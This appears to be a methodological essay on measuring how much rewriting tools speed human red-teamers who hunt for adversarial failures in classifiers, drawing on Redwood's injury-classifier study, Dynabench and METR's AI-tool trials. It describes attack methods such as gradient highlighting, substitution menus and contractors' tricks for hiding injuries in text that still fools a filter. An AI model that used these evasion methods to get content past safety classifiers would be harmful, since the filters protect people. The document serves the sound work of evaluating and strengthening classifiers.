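Searchers get better with practice. In *Dynabench*'s question-answering task, the one person who worked alone for *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* fooled the model on none of the attempts in the first session, then on 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. If this person had received a new tool for the last session and each attempt had taken the same time, the rise from 44% to 61% would have looked like a 1.4-fold speedup from the tool, although it came from practice. The evidence is thin, since it covers only 49 questions and the pairs of attackers showed no clear improvement. But a comparison in which everyone searches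 without the tool before getting it can't separate the tool's effect from that of practice.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. The same attackers found three-person sessions slow and tiring, and sometimes submitted a question without fully discussing it. If searchers always use the tool at the end of a long day, it may look less useful than it is.

The usual remedy is to have half of the searchers start with the tool and half without it. The experimenter should fix the group sizes and randomise only who goes into which group. Flipping a coin for each of 12 people produces an even split 23% of the time and a split of nine to three or worse about 15% of the time.

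Balancing the order does not help when searchers learn more in one arm than in the other. A ranked menu shows them which words lower the score, and they can type the same words the next day without it. The unassisted times would then be too short and the speedup too small. Comparing the arms using only the first period, before anyone has switched, is one check. In a small experiment this leaves little data, but a large difference between the first period and the later ones would be a warning.

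How often people switch between conditions also matters. Becker's team randomised individual tasks, which spread each programmer's easy and hard tasks over both arms. In a search for adversarial examples, switching with every text would let someone find a trick with the menu and reuse it a few minutes later without the menu. Switching daily gives people longer in each condition, but they still remember what worked. Assigning each person to one arm for the whole experiment prevents this carry-over but requires many more people.

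If searchers practice before the timed work, less of their rapid early learning happens during it. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data* recommends "dry" trials so that attackers can form ideas about a model's weaknesses before the real attempts. An experiment comparing two arms should give searchers equal practice with and without the tool. The practice should use a classifier that is not in the experiment, so that searchers don't start with an advantage against one of the targets.

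### The injury study's timed experiments

Ziegler and colleagues designed their main timed experiment to compare classifiers, so all the contractors had the tool. The four targets were the baseline classifier and three others, one for each round of attack, trained on the texts from that round and any earlier ones. The team put the four classifiers in a random order for each contractor, who worked on a different one each day. They collected 14 days of data so that every contractor would work on every classifier for at least three days.

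With this arrangement, the team could compare each contractor's speed on one classifier with the same person's speed on the others, and the random orders spread the effects of practice across the classifiers. But practice on one classifier could still help more with some classifiers than with others. When the team later tested each set of successful attacks on all four classifiers, the attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, while the final classifier resisted most attacks written against its predecessors. Tricks learned against the final classifier would therefore tend to help more against the baseline than baseline tricks would help against the final classifier. This could have shortened the baseline times and made the robustness gain look larger than it was.

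Contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking. Someone who knew they were facing the toughest one might give up early or take it as a challenge. The classifiers had slightly different thresholds, 0.0017 for the baseline and 0.0018 for the final one, but the web page rescaled the scores so that the threshold always appeared as 0.05. The rescaling was meant to keep the page consistent, but it also prevented contractors from identifying the classifier by its threshold. They could still have guessed from how hard it was to lower the score.

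Searchers will always know whether they have a tool, but experimenters can hide which version it is, as Bartolo and colleagues did with their assistants. Staff can also avoid telling searchers which arm they expect to do better, and can hide which arm each text came from when people label it.

Redwood's contractors clicked a button to clock in before they started. They could clock out themselves, and the page clocked them out automatically after five minutes of inactivity or when they closed it. This kept lunch breaks out of the total, but it may also have excluded some time spent thinking. A searcher with the tool's menu can keep clicking, while one without it may stare at a sentence for six minutes before typing anything. The cut-off could therefore shorten the recorded times of unassisted searchers more than those of assisted ones and make the tool look less useful. A page that tracks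 only its own activity will also count people as idle when they are working in another window.

Mulla and colleagues measured the time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. This counts thinking done away from the screen, but it also counts a night's sleep if the attacker solves the challenge the next morning. A screen recording would let the experimenter check what people were doing during the gaps.

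Each contractor should also spend about the same amount of time on every classifier, which was the purpose of the rotation. Suppose that two classifiers are equally robust, and that one searcher needs 10 minutes to find a failure in either while another needs 30. If each person spends two hours on each classifier, they find 16 failures per classifier in four hours of combined work, an average of one every 15 minutes. If the fast searcher instead spends three hours on classifier A and one on classifier B, while the slow searcher does the reverse, they find 20 failures in A and 12 in B, still in four hours each. B then appears 1.7 times as robust as A only because the fast searcher spent less time on it.

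An experimenter could instead ask each person to find the same number of failures. If the same two searchers had to find six each, the fast one would take one hour and the slow one three, for an average of 20 minutes per failure rather than 15. Both averages are valid, but they measure slightly different things because the slow searcher accounts for more of the total time under a quota, so a comparison needs the same stopping rule in both arms.

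A quota makes sense for building a dataset, and Bartolo's team collected 2,000 validated examples for each version of their task. For measuring how long searches take, a fixed number of hours is usually safer. Under a quota, a searcher who is far from reaching it without the tool may submit doubtful texts or quit, and the experiment is hard to budget for because it ends only when the slowest person has finished. With fixed hours, a slow searcher may find nothing, but those hours still count in the total.

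Ziegler and colleagues tested what the tool contributed by running a smaller experiment in which contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier without it. They do not say whether these contractors still had the live score or started from an injurious text. They also don't report how many contractors took part, how the team assigned them to conditions, or whether the assisted and unassisted searches took place in the same period.

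These gaps make the speedups of 1.5 and 1.7 hard to interpret. The speedup includes the benefit of the starting texts if the unassisted contractors used the page from the manual round, where they had the score but wrote from scratch, but not if they used the rewriting page with the menu and highlighting removed. If they did the unassisted work after weeks of practice with the tool, the speedup is probably too low. If different people worked in the two arms, it could be too high or too low. The comparison between the two classifiers' unassisted times is more reliable because the same uncertainty affects both, provided that the same people attacked both under the same conditions.

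### Pay and bonuses

Pay affects how hard people search and which texts they submit. Ziegler and colleagues hired through another company and did not have its hourly pay figures, so readers can't tell how much contractors could gain by working faster. Bartolo's team paid workers equally across all versions of the task to avoid giving one group a stronger incentive, but added a bonus in the versions where workers tried to beat the model. Workers earned it for each success that a separate group of workers confirmed. Paying the bonus only for confirmed successes gives people a reason not to submit doubtful ones.

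Paying the same bonus for each find in both arms can still create unequal incentives. If the tool doubles a person's speed, it also doubles their bonus earnings per hour. People who work in both arms may then save their effort for the days when they have the tool. Hourly pay with no bonus avoids this but gives them little reason to hurry. Another option is to pay an hourly rate and give prizes to the best searchers within each arm. An hour's work would then pay the same on average with or without the tool, and searchers would still be rewarded for finding more.

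### When people don't want to work without the tool

Searching for failures by hand is demanding. Ziegler and colleagues note that their contractors had to understand both the classifier and the definition of injury, and keep inventing new ways to describe injuries. People who know a tool could help may not want to work without it, and the trial of AI coding tools and its follow-up show how this reluctance can bias a comparison.

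In the original trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't shrink the ones they did with AI and count that as a gain in speed.

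The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the times they had reported for individual tasks showed that AI had increased their time by 19%, which is a speedup of 0.84 in the terms used for the injury classifier. Becker and colleagues could check the reported times against screen recordings, so they were not relying on memory alone. An experimenter who only asked red-teamers whether a tool had made them faster could get a similarly confident wrong answer.

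The forecasts also helped correct for a chance difference in task length. The tasks that allowed AI were slightly longer, and a simple comparison of average times showed a slowdown of 34%. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced it to 19%. An experiment with starting texts could make a similar adjustment if someone rated how explicit the injury was in each text before anyone knew which arm would receive it.

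METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, started a larger version in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many people were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

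In the new data, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the programmers who had returned from the original trial and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true reduction was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. Random assignment could not correct for this, since it only balances the tasks that people submit.

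Red-teamers can avoid unassisted work by declining to take part, stopping early, or skipping the texts that look hardest. Redwood's rewriting page had a skip button, and the attackers in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data* skipped passages that seemed too difficult and did not record how many. Suppose a searcher without a tool finds four failures in 80 minutes and spends another 40 minutes on texts they abandon. Leaving out the abandoned texts would give 20 minutes per failure found instead of 30. If people abandon more texts when they lack the tool, this omission would hide part of the tool's benefit.

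METR has proposed changing its own design by giving everyone fixed tasks, or by running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It has also proposed randomising by person, so that each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would have more reason to refuse to take part. Fixed tasks are easier to arrange for red-teamers than for programmers working on their own projects, because the experimenter already supplies the red-teamers' starting texts.

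Some of the programmers also did other work while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. A rewriting tool that takes several minutes to produce suggestions would cause the same problem. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether waiting counts as search time, and it should count if the searcher can't do other useful work while waiting.

### A design for 12 searchers

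Suppose a team wants to know how much highlighting and a menu of replacements speed up the search for failures, and how much harder its filter is to break after retraining. It has 12 searchers, two classifiers, and enough money for eight days of timed work at two hours a day. Each searcher can work on both classifiers, with and without the tools.

The team randomly divides the searchers into four groups of three, which work in these orders:

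| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original, no tool | Original, tool | Retrained, tool | Retrained, no tool |
| B | Original, tool | Retrained, no tool | Original, no tool | Retrained, tool |
| C | Retrained, no tool | Retrained, tool | Original, tool | Original, no tool |
| D | Retrained, tool | Original, no tool | Retrained, no tool | Original, tool |

Each day, exactly one group works in each condition, so no condition has an advantage from coming late. Over the first four days, each condition directly follows each of the others exactly once, which spreads the carry-over from one day to the next evenly across conditions. On days 5 to 8, each group repeats its four conditions in reverse order, so a searcher who improves by the same amount every day gains equally in all four.

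Before day 1, every searcher practises for two hours with the tool and two hours without it, against a third classifier. In the timed sessions, both arms use the same web page, with the same instructions, a live score, and starting texts that contain injuries. The unassisted version lacks only the highlighting, the menu and the suggested insertions. The team bans chatbots and other language models in both arms and records the searchers' screens. If the team expected real attackers to use chatbots, it would allow them in both arms instead.

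The team draws the starting texts at random and divides them into four sets before assigning any searchers. It rotates the sets so that three searchers work on each set in every condition, and no searcher sees the same text twice. Searchers work through the texts in a fixed order. They may skip a text, but the clock keeps running and the page records the skip.

The page rescales both classifiers' scores so that the displayed threshold is the same, and it doesn't name the classifier. Labellers see the submitted texts in mixed order, with no indication of which arm each text came from or which classifier it targeted. Searchers agree not to discuss tactics with one another until the experiment ends.

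The clock starts when a searcher opens the first text and stops after two hours of work. Searchers use a pause button for breaks. After ten minutes without activity, the page shows a prompt to confirm that the searcher is still working, and the team checks long gaps against the recording. Time spent on an unfinished text counts toward the total. Each condition gets 48 hours of search, which would produce about 65 to 220 successes at the speeds of Redwood's contractors.

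Everyone earns the same hourly rate, plus a bonus for completing all eight days. The three people with the most validated failures in each condition receive equal prizes. Before assignment, the team explains that half of the days will be without the tool, so that anyone who objects can decline, and it records how many do. If someone leaves partway through, the team keeps their completed hours and successes and reports which condition they were working in. A reserve searcher can then follow the same order from day 1.

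On day 1, three people work in each condition, and nobody has carried over anything from an earlier timed session. The team compares that day's results with those of the whole experiment. If the speedup is much larger on day 1 than afterwards, searchers may have been using what the menu taught them on the days when they didn't have it. With three people per condition, the difference could also be chance.

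## Calculating a speedup from search times

If searchers in one arm work for T minutes and labellers confirm k of their finds, then

time per validated failure = T / k

T includes the time spent on texts that searchers abandoned, on submissions that labellers rejected, and on whatever text was open when work stopped. A tool speedup of 1.5 means that people with the tool take two-thirds as long as people without it, so the tool saves 33% of their time, not 50%.

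### Searches that end without a find

Here are the results of an invented experiment in which searchers get ten texts in each arm and up to 30 minutes for each text:

| Arm | Minutes taken by successful searches | Texts unbroken after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 6, 11, 17, 26 | 6 |
| With the tool | 4, 6, 9, 12, 14, 18, 21, 28 | 2 |

Searchers without the tool spent 240 minutes and broke four texts, or 60 minutes per broken text. That total includes 180 minutes on six texts they never broke. Searchers with the tool spent 172 minutes and broke eight texts, or 21.5 minutes per broken text, so the speedup was 2.8. Averaging only the successful searches leaves out the time spent on failed ones and shows almost no speedup, with 15 minutes per search without the tool and 14 with it.

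Averaging only the successful searches understates the difference between the arms, because the 30-minute limit cuts off slow searches, and it cuts off more of them in the slower arm. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, successful searches will average 13.3 minutes against a classifier that takes 45 minutes per find on average, and 14.9 minutes against one that takes 1,000, even though the second is 22 times as hard to break.

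Statisticians call an unfinished search censored, because the experimenter knows only that success would have taken more than 30 minutes. Counting unfinished searches as successes at 30 minutes is also wrong. In the example, it would give averages of 24 and 17.2 minutes, and a speedup of only 1.4.

Dividing total time by finds handles censoring correctly if the chance of success per minute is a constant, λ. The probability of searching for t minutes without success is then e^(−λt), and a success at the end of those minutes multiplies this by λ. Multiplying the terms for all the searches together gives

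λ^k × e^(−λT)

This is largest when λ = k/T, so the best estimate of the average time to a find, 1/λ, is T/k. An unfinished search adds its minutes to T and nothing to k.

In practice, the chance of success may rise as a searcher gets the score down, or fall once they have used up their easy ideas. A Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't assume a constant chance. It estimates the share of texts still unbroken after each minute, using every search until it ended. It does assume that unfinished searches ended for reasons unrelated to how they were going. A fixed time limit meets this condition, but skipping a text because it looks hopeless does not, since that text would probably have taken longer than the others. T/k still correctly gives the average time searchers took per find, including time on skipped texts, but it would underestimate the time needed to break a text they weren't free to skip.

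If an arm produces no finds, T/k is undefined, but the data still set a lower limit on the average time per find. If the chance of success is constant and the average time is m, the probability of finding nothing in T minutes is e^(−T/m), which is about 5% when m is a third of T. A team that finds nothing in 48 hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average time is more than 16 hours.

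### When the mean and the median disagree

T/k is a mean, and a few very long searches can raise it a lot. When the chance of success is constant, the median time is 69% of the mean, so a mean of 26 minutes per find corresponds to a median of 18. The speedup is then the same whether it is calculated from means or medians, because the 69% applies to both arms and cancels out.

If a tool helps more with some texts than others, the mean and median search times can move in opposite directions. Suppose five texts take 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 minutes to break without a tool, and 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 minutes with it. The mean falls from 20 minutes to 12, a speedup of 1.7, while the median rises from 10 minutes to 12, a speedup of 0.83. Reading the tool's menu slows people down on easy texts but saves them from the hour-long search. A team paying for search time should use the mean, because the tool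 cut total search time from 100 minutes to 60. The median better describes what will happen with a typical text.

Censoring can also make the median impossible to calculate. In the experiment with the 30-minute limit, fewer than half of the unassisted searches succeeded, so we know only that their median time is more than 30 minutes.

### Time per question and time per error

In Bartolo and colleagues' question-writing experiment, the assistant that offered the hardest questions first gave a speedup of 1.03 in median time per question, but 6.6 in time per validated error.

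Bartolo and colleagues call the time per validated error a median but give no formula for it. In all 20 versions of the task, the published figure is between 1.2 and 1.5 times the median time per question divided by the error rate. Without an assistant, for example, that division gives 57.2/0.0063, or about 9,080 seconds, while the published figure is 11,537. The figure also can't be the median time spent writing the successful questions, which would be more like a minute than three hours.

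One possible explanation is that they divided the mean time per question by the error rate. The mean without an assistant would then have been about 73 seconds (11,537 × 0.0063). This is longer than the median of 57.2 seconds, as expected if a few questions took a very long time.

If so, the choice between mean and median also affected how useful the assistant looked. When it offered the most probable questions first, the median time per question fell by a factor of 1.5. The implied mean fell from about 73 seconds to 54, a speedup of 1.35, so the assistant helped less with slow questions than with typical ones. This would explain why the speedup per validated error was only 1.3.

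Assistants also helped workers who were trying to fool the model, which is closer to red-teaming. These are the results for three versions of that adversarial task:

| Help given | Median seconds per question | Validated error rate | Seconds per validated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Suggested questions | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Suggested questions and answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

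Both assistants were trained on questions people wrote to fool earlier models, and both suggested the questions that the current model answered worst. With the assistant that suggested only questions, people took slightly longer per question but found validated errors 3.9 times as fast. Suggesting answers as well raised this speedup to 7.3 times.

Bartolo and colleagues say in their abstract that assistants made workers over 30% faster and raised the rate of fooling the model more than fivefold, but no single version of the adversarial task did both. The fastest version cut the median time per question by 37% but only tripled the rate of fooling the model. The version in the last row of the table multiplied that rate by 5.1 but cut the time by 28%. It was also better on time per validated error, which combines speed and success, at 668 seconds compared with 988 for the fastest version.

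### The uncertainty of a ratio

Even if nothing about the searchers or the classifier changed, repeating an experiment would produce a different number of finds. With a constant chance of success, a count of k finds typically varies by about √k. An arm with 100 finds therefore has an uncertainty of about 10, or 10%, and so does its time per find. For a ratio of two times, the squared percentage uncertainties add, at least approximately. Statisticians make the calculation with natural logarithms, which turn a ratio into a difference:

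standard error of ln(speedup) = √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of finds in the two arms. The 95% confidence interval runs from the speedup divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the speedup multiplied by the same factor, where SE is the standard error.

The invented experiment had four finds in one arm and eight in the other. The standard error of the log speedup is √(1/4 + 1/8), or 0.61, and e^(1.96 × 0.61) is about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying the speedup of 2.8 by 3.3 gives a 95% interval from 0.8 to 9.3, so the tool might have done nothing or slowed people down a little.

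The precision of a speedup estimate depends on the number of finds, not the number of attempts. In the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, an error rate of 0.63% on 2,000 questions is about 13 errors, while 4.02% is about 80. By the same formula, the speedup of 6.6 has an interval of roughly 3.6 to 12. The assistant clearly helped, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on those 13 errors.

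### The injury classifier's times

Ziegler and colleagues published a 95% interval for each of their four times, in minutes per successful attack:

| Target classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 [16, 24] | 13 [12, 14] |
| After three rounds of attack and retraining | 44 [31, 67] | 26 [24, 29] |

The reported times are the total time spent rewriting divided by the number of "successful" rewrites, which could mean either the texts that labellers confirmed as injurious or all the texts that contractors submitted. Labellers confirmed 84% of the tool-assisted test texts, so if the count includes every submitted text, the assisted times per confirmed failure would be about 15 and 31 minutes rather than 13 and 26. The robustness gain would still be 2.0 if labellers had confirmed the same share of texts for both classifiers.

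The intervals for the times give approximate intervals for the ratios. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. For the baseline classifier, the standard errors are ln(24/16)/3.92, or 0.103, without the tool and ln(14/12)/3.92, or 0.039, with it. The standard error of the logarithm of the speedup is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.111. The speedup is 20/13, or 1.54, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.9.

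The same steps give the other intervals in this table. They are rough calculations from the published times, not results that Ziegler and colleagues reported:

| Ratio | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speedup, baseline classifier | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Tool speedup, retrained classifier | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Robustness gain, with the tool | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Robustness gain, without the tool | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.4 |

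Ziegler and colleagues did publish an interval of 1.5 to 3.5 for the last ratio, which is close to the rough interval. They rounded the published times to whole minutes, so small differences are expected.

The intervals for both tool speedups exclude 1, so the tool probably helped. Ziegler and colleagues also mention an informal experiment in which the tool increased the rate of finding adversarial examples by a factor of 10. That is far above both intervals, so the informal experiment probably compared different things from the timed one.

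Most of the uncertainty in the speedups comes from the unassisted searches. If the chance of success was constant, an interval as wide as 31 to 67 minutes would correspond to about 26 successes, or 19 hours of searching. By comparison, contractors with the tool produced 1,584 test texts against the four classifiers. A few more days of unassisted search would have narrowed the speedup intervals much more than the same time with the tool.

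Two versions of the abstract also differ on how much retraining increased the search time without the tool. In the published paper's abstract, Ziegler and colleagues say that retraining doubled the search time with and without the tool. The abstract on the conference's website still says that it tripled the time without the tool. The figures of 20 and 44 minutes give an estimate of 2.2 times, although the interval doesn't rule out a tripling.

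It would be easy to conclude from speedups of 1.5 and 1.7 that the tool is more useful against a more robust classifier. This is plausible, since searchers without help may run out of ideas sooner when the classifier is harder to fool. To test it, we can divide one speedup by the other:

(44/26) / (20/13) = 1.10

The rough 95% interval for this ratio is 0.7 to 1.7. The tool's speedup could be anywhere from 30% smaller to 70% larger against the retrained classifier, so the data are too imprecise to show whether retraining changed it. Dividing the unassisted robustness gain by the assisted one also gives 1.10, because it uses the same four times in a different order. The data are therefore also too imprecise to show whether retraining protected the classifier better against unassisted attackers than against assisted ones.

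### Several finds from one person

The formula for the standard error treats every find as independent, but finds by the same person are often correlated. A fast searcher contributes many finds, and someone who discovers a trick will reuse it. Surge AI, one of the companies that supplied Redwood's contractors, wrote that once its workers found a line of attack that worked, they could "double down" and explore variations on it. One of their texts describes "wine-colored wetness" leaving a man's body instead of saying he was bleeding. Ten finds that replace blood with another red liquid tell us less about the classifier than ten unrelated ones. If colleagues share their tricks, finds by different people will also be correlated.

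In this invented experiment, six people each search for the same number of hours with and without a tool:

| Searcher | Finds without the tool | Finds with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 21 |
| C | 18 | 19 |
| D | 15 | 16 |
| E | 14 | 15 |
| F | 13 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

The speedup is 1.5, and the formula gives an interval of 1.2 to 1.9. But A accounts for most of the improvement. Without A, the totals would be 80 and 90, and the speedup would be 1.1. If the team hired another six people, the result would depend on whether any of them benefited as much from the tool as A did, and the formula doesn't account for this.

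Resampling by person accounts for differences between searchers. The experimenter draws six names at random from the six searchers, replacing each name after it is drawn, so some may appear more than once. Each time a name is drawn, all of that person's hours and finds from both arms go into the new dataset. The experimenter calculates the speedup for that dataset, then repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting speedups, which for these six people runs from about 1.1 to 2.2. It is wider than the formula's interval because A is missing from a third of the datasets and appears three or more times in 6% of them.

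This method, called a cluster bootstrap, still tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few people. Another check is to calculate each person's own speedup, average the logarithms, and use Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of people. Here this gives a speedup of 1.3, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.1. The estimate is lower because it gives each person equal weight and reduces the influence of A's threefold improvement. It measures how much the tool would help a typical searcher rather than how much it would increase the group's output. The interval includes 1, so with only six people, the data don't rule out the possibility that the tool wouldn't help a typical searcher at all.

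For their tool-assisted times, Ziegler and colleagues resampled individual rewriting attempts, not contractors. An interval of 12 to 14 minutes therefore shows how much the average might vary if the same contractors made more attempts of the same kind. It is probably too narrow to predict how long a new group of contractors would take. This matters less for the assisted robustness gain because every contractor attacked both classifiers, so differences in their general speed largely cancel out.

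### How many finds an experiment needs

The same formula shows how large an experiment must be. Experimenters usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that excludes 1 if the tool really has the speedup they hope to detect. With equal numbers of finds in the two arms, each arm needs

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln speedup)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a speedup of 1.5 takes about 95 finds per arm, a speedup of 2 takes 33, and a speedup of 1.2 takes about 470.

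At the injury study's speeds, 95 finds against the baseline classifier would take 32 hours without the tool and 21 with it, or about 52 hours in total. Against the retrained classifier, the total would be about 111 hours, because each find takes roughly twice as long. Tools for attacking a classifier therefore take longer to evaluate when the classifier is more robust. Giving both arms equal hours, rather than waiting for equal numbers of finds, requires the same total time.

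These figures assume that all finds are independent. If the tool helps some people more than others, the variance of the logarithm of the speedup increases from 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ to

1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + s²/J

where J is the number of people who work in both arms and s is the standard deviation of their individual log speedups. Take s = 0.3, which would mean that about two-thirds of people have speedups between 1.1 and 2.0 when the typical speedup is 1.5. With 12 people, the experiment then needs about 150 finds per arm instead of 95, and with six people it needs about 340. With four people, no number of finds is enough, because the last term alone exceeds the variance that 80% power allows.

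Assigning each person to only one arm is much worse, because differences in people's general speed no longer cancel out. If the standard deviation of people's log speeds is 0.5, the experiment needs at least 24 people in each arm, however long they search. With that spread, someone one standard deviation above average is about 1.6 times as fast as the average person.

The 12-person design in the previous section provides 48 hours of search in each of its four conditions. If the tool's true speedup is 1.5, s is 0.3, and unassisted searchers are as fast as Redwood's, the design has about an 84% chance of detecting the speedup against the original classifier, but only a 61% chance against the retrained one. Raising the second figure to 80% would take about 91 hours per condition. A team with a limited budget could move some hours from the original classifier to the retrained one, as long as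 everyone still spent equal time with and without the tool on each classifier.

Finding out whether a tool helps more against one classifier than another takes far more searching than measuring a single speedup, because the result depends on four uncertain times instead of two. Suppose the speedup is 10% larger against the retrained classifier, as the injury study's estimates suggest. Even if all finds were independent, detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 3,450 finds in each of the four conditions, or about 5,900 hours of searching at the speeds of Redwood's contractors.

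## What a speedup figure does and does not show

Redwood gave three figures for how much its rewriting tool helped people find failures: "about 1000x cheaper", "something like 10x" and "twice as fast". They differ so much mainly because each compares the tool with a different baseline.

### Three comparisons for one tool

The largest speedup figure comes from Redwood's 2022 announcement of its results. The team estimated that 0.003% of the sentences that got past the baseline classifier contained an injury. A tester sampling at random would therefore need to label about 30,000 texts to find one failure, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one every 13 minutes, for about $8.

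A reader objected that this was not a like-for-like comparison, because contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than random sampling does. Ziegler agreed and pointed to the later experiments that timed contractors with and without the tool. Those times show that little of the saving came from the tool. At $8 for 13 minutes, the 20 minutes an unassisted contractor needed would cost about $12. Deliberate search without the tool was already about 800 times cheaper than random sampling, and the tool cut the remaining cost by about a third.

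The $8 and the $10,000 also buy different kinds of sentences. Random sampling finds sentences the generator actually writes, while contractors could submit ones it would almost never write. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because a stricter rule would have slowed the contractors down.

Ziegler gave the figure of 10 in a reply to another reader, and said the team had not measured it as rigorously. It matches an informal experiment in the first version of the paper, which lists the result among the project's main contributions. One contractor attacked a classifier trained on the manual and paraphrased examples, spending up to 30 minutes on each text and skipping any that looked unpromising. The contractor produced a confirmed success every 20 minutes with the substitution menu, but only one success in three and a half hours without it, and found working without it much more frustrating.

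A single find is too little data to estimate the average time per find precisely. If the chance of success is constant, one find in 210 minutes is compatible with an average anywhere from 38 minutes to 138 hours. Even if the 20-minute figure were exact, the speedup could be as low as 1.9 or higher than 400. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between this result and the speedups of 1.5 and 1.7 in the timed experiments.

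The third figure, from those timed experiments, appears in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, where Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reported that the tools made contractors "twice as fast" at finding weak adversarial examples. This is the only like-for-like comparison with more than one searcher, but the figure is rounded up from the measured speedups. In the same post, Ziegler said that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved.

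| Claim | What the tool was compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1000x cheaper | Labelling random output | A failure rate estimated from two failures |
| Something like 10x | The same page without the substitution menu | One contractor, with one find in the unassisted arm |
| Twice as fast | Contractors without the tool | Timed experiments with speedups of 1.5 and 1.7 |

The same question applies to a claim in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). The paper describes an AI agent that chooses and runs attacks on language models after an operator explains the goal in ordinary language. In a case study, the agent ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The paper presents this as direct validation of its claim that the agent shortens red-teaming from weeks to hours.

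The case study supports the "hours" figure, but supporting "weeks" would require timing people as they ran an equivalent set of attacks with the older software. Both times would also have to measure the same thing, either elapsed time or paid labour. The three hours are elapsed time, and the operator only had to set objectives and review results, so the saving in paid labour could be larger or smaller than the saving in elapsed time. Hundreds of attacks may also expose the same weakness, so the number of attacks can't be treated as the number of validated failures.

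### A fast tool and a robust classifier

A tool speedup can't show how hard a classifier is to break. Redwood's tool gave a similar speedup against both classifiers, although the retrained one took about twice as long to break.

A tool can also stop working for reasons unrelated to robustness. Redwood's menu needs a numerical score to rank its suggestions, and its highlighting needs a gradient. In the comments on Ziegler's follow-up post, Quintin Pope showed GPT-3 a text that had fooled the injury classifier. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly, but usually found it when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a failure found by attacking one model often won't work on another. He wrote that what matters is how easily someone can find a failure by using the tools to attack the model in question.

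Pope agreed that such an attack would be interesting but noted that the tools might be hard to adapt. A model that reasons in words and then answers yes or no doesn't have a single score whose gradient the tools can follow. He suggested asking the model several times and using the share of "yes" answers as a score. Without a change like this, the tools might give no speedup against this kind of classifier, even if a person could break the classifier by hand in five minutes.

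### Severe failures

Most of the failures in the timed experiments were mild or ambiguous. Ziegler guessed that the speedup would be much larger for severe failures because of the amount of editing involved, but the team did not test this. To hide one explicit death, for example, a colleague had gone over part of the text several times, replacing many of its words with the menu's best suggestions. Doing this by hand would have been far more laborious.

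The tool could also contribute less when someone wants to keep a death explicit, because they have to reject any suggestion that softens it.

If Ziegler's guess is right, testing it would take fairly little work, because large speedups are easy to detect. Suppose that severe failures take 40 minutes each to find with the tool and 200 without it, a speedup of 5. Finding ten in each arm would take 40 hours and give a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12, just enough to show that the speedup was larger than the 1.7 measured for ordinary failures of the retrained classifier.

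### The parts of the tool

Ziegler also noted that the team had not analysed the parts of the tool separately. The total speedup can't show which of them helped. Here are two invented sets of times that both fall from 20 minutes to 13 when searchers get the whole tool:

| Help given | Minutes per find if the menu does all the work | Minutes per find if the parts only work together |
|---|---|---|
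| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Highlighting only | 20 | 20 |
| Menu only | 13 | 20 |
| Both | 13 | 13 |

A team could drop the highlighting in the first case, but dropping it in the second would make the menu useless. The team would have to test all four versions of the page to tell these cases apart.

Measuring the effect of a minor feature takes a lot of work. If highlighting makes people who already have the menu 1.1 times as fast, detecting this with 80% power would take about 1,700 finds with highlighting and 1,700 without it. At around 13 minutes per find, that is nearly 800 hours of searching. A team may reasonably keep the feature without knowing whether it helps, but it shouldn't then cite the total speedup as evidence that the feature helps.

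### What searchers are asked to find

Surge AI selected Redwood's contractors for their background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and the patience to keep trying. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. One method that worked was to state what had to happen to prevent an injury, then say that it hadn't happened. In Surge's example, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the timer runs out.

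Most of the contractors' successful texts, like this example, only implied an injury. Ziegler and colleagues picked three texts at random from the last round of training data. In one, a man tells someone to say hello to his brother in "Inferno", which suggests the brother is dead. In another, a fighter's trouser leg darkens from the inside.

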